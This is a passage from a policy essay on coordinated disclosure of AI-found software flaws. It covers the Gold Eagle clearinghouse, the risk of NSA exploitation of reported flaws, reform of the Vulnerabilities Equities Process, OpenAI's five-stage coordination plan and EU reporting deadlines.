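The Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA (through the Defense Department, which the order calls the Department of War) and CISA (through the Department of Homeland Security). So the NSA and CISA formally have equal standing in the clearinghouse, and neither runs it.

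The NSA has more power in another part of the order, where its director decides which AI models are capable enough at cyber tasks to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA's director and others. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Otto described the 30 days as coming before public release. The order's wording is worse for defenders, because the trusted partners would presumably include the large software makers, which would also have to wait.

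The order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of AI models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. In mid-October the administration still hadn't published its framework, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

The order directed CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the covered models "where appropriate". But it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital that gets nothing has no legal claim under it.

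### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The announcement came 12 days after the order's deadline. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise reports of flaws from several industries. It listed the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as participating agencies, but did not name any companies or say how many reports had been received or flaws fixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the effort as a "wartime footing" for patching.

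Reports come in through VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also operates CERT/CC. Software, including AI, sorts the reports and passes the important ones to CERT/CC's analysts, who may then contact the makers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). So a finder who uses Gold Eagle deals first with a civilian coordinator. But the institute is federally funded, and the published descriptions don't specify which agencies can read a report once it is in the system.

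Gold Eagle adds to traditional disclosure programmes and doesn't replace them, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Whoever finds a flaw can still write directly to the volunteer without telling the government.

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear how much the clearinghouse would achieve. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security, wanted the Treasury to record a baseline immediately, because otherwise nobody could later tell whether Gold Eagle had helped. The total number of reports would be a poor measure, since the same flaw might be reported ten times. The number of flaws that makers fixed sooner because of Gold Eagle would be more useful, but hard to measure.

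### Could the NSA use a reported flaw?

The two public documents that set up Gold Eagle, the executive order and the launch announcement, do not forbid agencies to use a reported flaw for spying or attack. They also do not mention the VEP, the process in which US agencies decide whether to keep a flaw secret. Participants may, however, have signed agreements that restrict what agencies do with reports.

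The VEP might not fill the gap. Crowell & Moring's *To Disclose or Not To Disclose* (2017) quotes the policy's aim of disclosing flaws "discovered by the United States Government", but an AI company that reports the missing length check has discovered it without the government's help. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* also says that the VEP is separate from agencies' programmes for handling reports from outsiders. The order tells the clearinghouse to discover flaws too, and these look much more like the government's own. The VEP should apply to them, which would let an agency argue for keeping one secret.

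The danger is greatest if the AI company tells only the clearinghouse. The NSA could then read the foreign ministry's files for as long as nobody told the volunteer. If the company also tells the volunteer on the same day, the government can't keep the flaw secret from them, but the NSA could still use it until the ministry installed the patch, which may take months.

None of this shows that the NSA has misused a report, or even that it can read them all. The day after Gold Eagle's launch, the NSA joined CISA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in publishing guidance on good disclosure practice, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. But that guidance is for software makers and doesn't bind the NSA's hackers, and a foreign maintainer has no way to check what happens to a report.

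The government could publish a rule that agencies may use submitted reports only to protect and repair systems. But the NSA may already hold a flaw when somebody reports it, and wouldn't want the report to end an operation that relies on it. The agency could file a digital fingerprint of each flaw it holds, much as Anthropic does in its ledger, so that an inspector could check whether it had the flaw before the report arrived. Under this rule, the NSA would lose the use of only the flaws it learned about from people who were trying to get them fixed.

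### The argument over a central body

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government didn't need to step in. Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, he said, before the Trump administration cut the agency's staff, ended an important arrangement for working with companies and froze many of its partnerships. He would rehire the staff and rebuild those relationships. He makes a strong case that CISA should lead, but the agency might not have been able to handle the reports of 2026 even with its old staff, because AI has increased their number so much.

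Moussouris objected to the Treasury's leadership for a different reason. Researchers and software makers have trusted CERT/CC for decades and have worked with CISA, but they have no such history with the Treasury. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which helps explain why the Treasury is in charge. But the volunteer has never dealt with a bank regulator and may well ignore an email from one.

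She also thought CERT/CC had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Such a wait would cancel much of the benefit of finding the flaw early. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each month and the analysts can handle 600. After six months, 2,400 reports are waiting, and a new one waits four months even if the analysts take them in order. AI can move urgent reports to the front of the queue, but the analysts still have to handle them.

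A central store of unpatched flaws could also be stolen. Moussouris called such a store "a juicy target for adversaries", since a thief could get all the flaws in one place. It also gives thieves one more place to try, because the maintainers still keep their own copies. The Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA tools showed that even a spy agency can lose such a collection. The store's operators could limit the damage from a theft by deleting technical details once the maintainers have them, and keeping only enough to recognise duplicates.

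The best argument for a central body is that it could save maintainers work. Moussouris herself said that a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the government ran it well. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was already a little out of date because organisations had become better at using the models. The experience of curl's maintainers with Anthropic's scanner suggests otherwise, and the Linux kernel's team still receives many duplicates.

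But the clearinghouse can remove duplicates only among the reports it receives. Moussouris and Lorenc both expected most researchers to keep writing directly to maintainers. If ten people find the missing length check and two of them use Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse can merge those two reports, but the volunteer still receives nine. Coordinating the government's own scans looks more realistic, because agencies can agree on who searches what.

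Lorenc thought Gold Eagle would be better used to tell people about a flaw and what to do about it. The government knows which industries criminals and foreign spies are attacking, so it can tell a hospital which of this month's 300 patches to install tonight. To do this, it needs to know that a patch exists and that attackers are interested in the flaw. It seldom needs a working exploit, or details of the flaw before the software's maker has them.

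Several private groups already do similar work. IBM and Red Hat have Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has Akrites, and Lorenc's company, Chainguard, has Athena, so he has a stake in how the work is divided. Others want to improve the public records that everyone uses. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system.

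Soon after Trump signed the order, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io, argued more broadly that the 30-day period makes it normal for AI companies to warn the government before defenders, and that the order leaves the flood of reports to systems designed for human-paced research. The first criticism seems right, based on the order's wording. The second was fair in June, but Gold Eagle's sorting of reports in VINCE is at least an attempt to address the problem.

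### Healey and Daniel's case for moving beyond the VEP

When the US government finds or buys a flaw itself, rather than having it sent in to be fixed, it has to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for attack. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that this decision process must change because AI will find so many more flaws. Michael Daniel defended keeping some flaws when he was White House cybersecurity coordinator, and Jason Healey made the best-known estimate of how many the government holds. They point out that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers.

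A large number of flaws is a reason to change the disclosure process only if several other premises are true, and some of those premises are much stronger than others.

Outsiders are likely to find flaws that the government keeps secret sooner if a model on general sale can find them. This is less certain for the hardest flaws, which cheap models have mostly failed to reproduce and which an agency has good reason to prefer. If a third of the NSA's secret flaws were easy to find and the rest were hard, the agency should report the easy third quickly.

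Another premise is that agencies will find too many flaws to judge one at a time. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed only 39 through the VEP. If AI raised the number of new cases to 2,000 a year, each agency would have to look at about eight every working day, but only disputes go to the review board. If agencies disagreed about 5 percent of the cases, the board would have a manageable 100 a year, or roughly eight at each monthly meeting. At 50,000 cases a year and the same rate of disagreement, it would have more than 200 at each meeting, and officials would have to decide by category. For instance, they could report every flaw in medical software without discussion.

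The case for change also gets stronger if an agency loses less by reporting a flaw than it used to. An agency with a strong model may find another flaw to replace it within days. It could then report the missing length check, protect the 200 hospitals and use the new flaw to get into the ministry.

The best reply to that last point is that AI may make useful secret flaws scarcer. If software makers run the same models and fix what they find, the few flaws that remain will be ones that nobody else can find. They would be harder to replace and less dangerous to keep, so there would be more reason to keep them secret. Defenders of secrecy can add that China and Russia would keep the flaws they find secret whatever the United States did, and that hospitals already have hundreds of known flaws to patch.

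This reply holds only for a small number of hard flaws, and only if the agency regularly checks that the models outsiders can use still can't find them. It also assumes that makers have fixed nearly everything the models can find, but the backlog shows that they are far from doing so. It doesn't address the risk of theft either, because once somebody has stolen the exploit, a flaw that only the NSA could find is as easy to use as any other.

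So the evidence supports a stronger presumption of disclosure, with exceptions for flaws that have passed such a test. The VEP already favours disclosure on paper, but the president can rewrite its charter. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* proposed making disclosure the default in law, which a later administration would find harder to drop. A law would still have to define the exceptions, and judges and the public would rarely see how agencies applied them.

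### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI published a plan in October 2026 that puts maintainers in charge. It grew out of the two-month response to the PHP2Shell flaws. The security firm Calif had found one of the two with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, found both independently. The plan is for critical flaws that affect many products at once, and Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

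1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build a fix and test it. They also run AI models on the patch to look for ways around it and for similar flaws.
2. Organisations that can protect others get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, or a security company might write firewall rules.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication date are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
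5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

Whether an organisation is told early depends on how many others it can protect, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Each organisation told gets only the details its job requires. A company watching for attacks may need only the traces an intruder leaves in network logs, while one that tests a firewall rule may need a working exploit. In the invented example, the firewall company would qualify for early notice, but the organisation that can't protect any hospital would not.

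Governments are told third, after the first protective companies. For PHP, this group included CISA, two White House offices and foreign partners. This order gives an intelligence agency less time with an unfixed flaw, although governments still hear before most website owners do. The plan, as Zorz describes it, doesn't say what officials may do with the information.

The maintainers make the final decision on early access. That is sensible because they know the software and have to maintain the fix, but a few tired volunteers may find it hard to refuse a large AI company or the White House. OpenAI wrote that it led the coalition while PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. The company had the model, the engineers and the contacts, so it probably had considerable influence over who was told what.

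The PHP response also shows how hard it is to keep a flaw secret. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the early work a model of cooperation, but says the cooperation broke down at release. Attackers made their first attempts four days before the patches came out, and some website owners took their sites offline while they waited. The early attacks could be explained by a leak or by independent discovery, since two firms had already found the same flaw separately. The early warning still did some good if it gave companies such as Cloudflare time to prepare filters.

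Under the plan, responders reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks or attackers start using it. OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how long a flaw should stay secret and how to weigh the benefit of warning more people against the risk of a leak. It has also asked whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to patch machines they own or manage but can no longer log in to. This could protect a forgotten hospital server, but a faulty patch might stop the server from working, and nobody could log in to fix it.

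### The European duty to report

European law sets reporting deadlines that maintainers can't extend. Since 11 September 2026, companies covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are using. They must notify ENISA and a national response team within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and send a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to 1seal's *research disclosure policy*. A later issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) also lists a 14-day deadline for the final report.

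| | Which flaws | When authorities hear | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | Critical flaws in widely used software | At the third of five stages | Maintainers |
| Gold Eagle | Any that a finder chooses to submit | When the finder submits it | The finder |
| EU law | Flaws that attackers are using | Within 24 hours of the maker learning of the attacks | The law |

The legal deadline can conflict with a planned period of secrecy. Suppose a company that sells PHP-based software in Europe had learned of the attacks when they began on 17 October. It might have had to notify the authorities by the 18th, three days before the patch, even if PHP's maintainers wanted to wait. Under 1seal's policy, such legal duties override the secrecy its partners agree to.

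In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security specialists objected to the duty in an open letter. They feared that governments would use the reports for spying, that thieves would try to steal the collected reports, and that researchers would become less willing to report flaws. They wanted an explicit ban on using the reports for intelligence or attack, and a deadline that started only once a fix was available.

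The first two objections are much like those to Gold Eagle, but the European list will probably be far smaller, because attackers use so few published flaws and some of those are in products the Act doesn't cover. Keeping the listed flaws secret also protects users less, because at least one attacker already knows about each of them. But the listed flaws work in real attacks, and a leak could let many other attackers use a flaw that only one group knew about.

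A ban on offensive use wouldn't hurt defenders, but waiting for the fix before giving notice would, because authorities couldn't warn hospitals while attackers knew about the flaw and there was no patch. The first notice could name the product and explain how to protect it, for example by disconnecting it from the internet, but leave out how the exploit works until the patch is ready.
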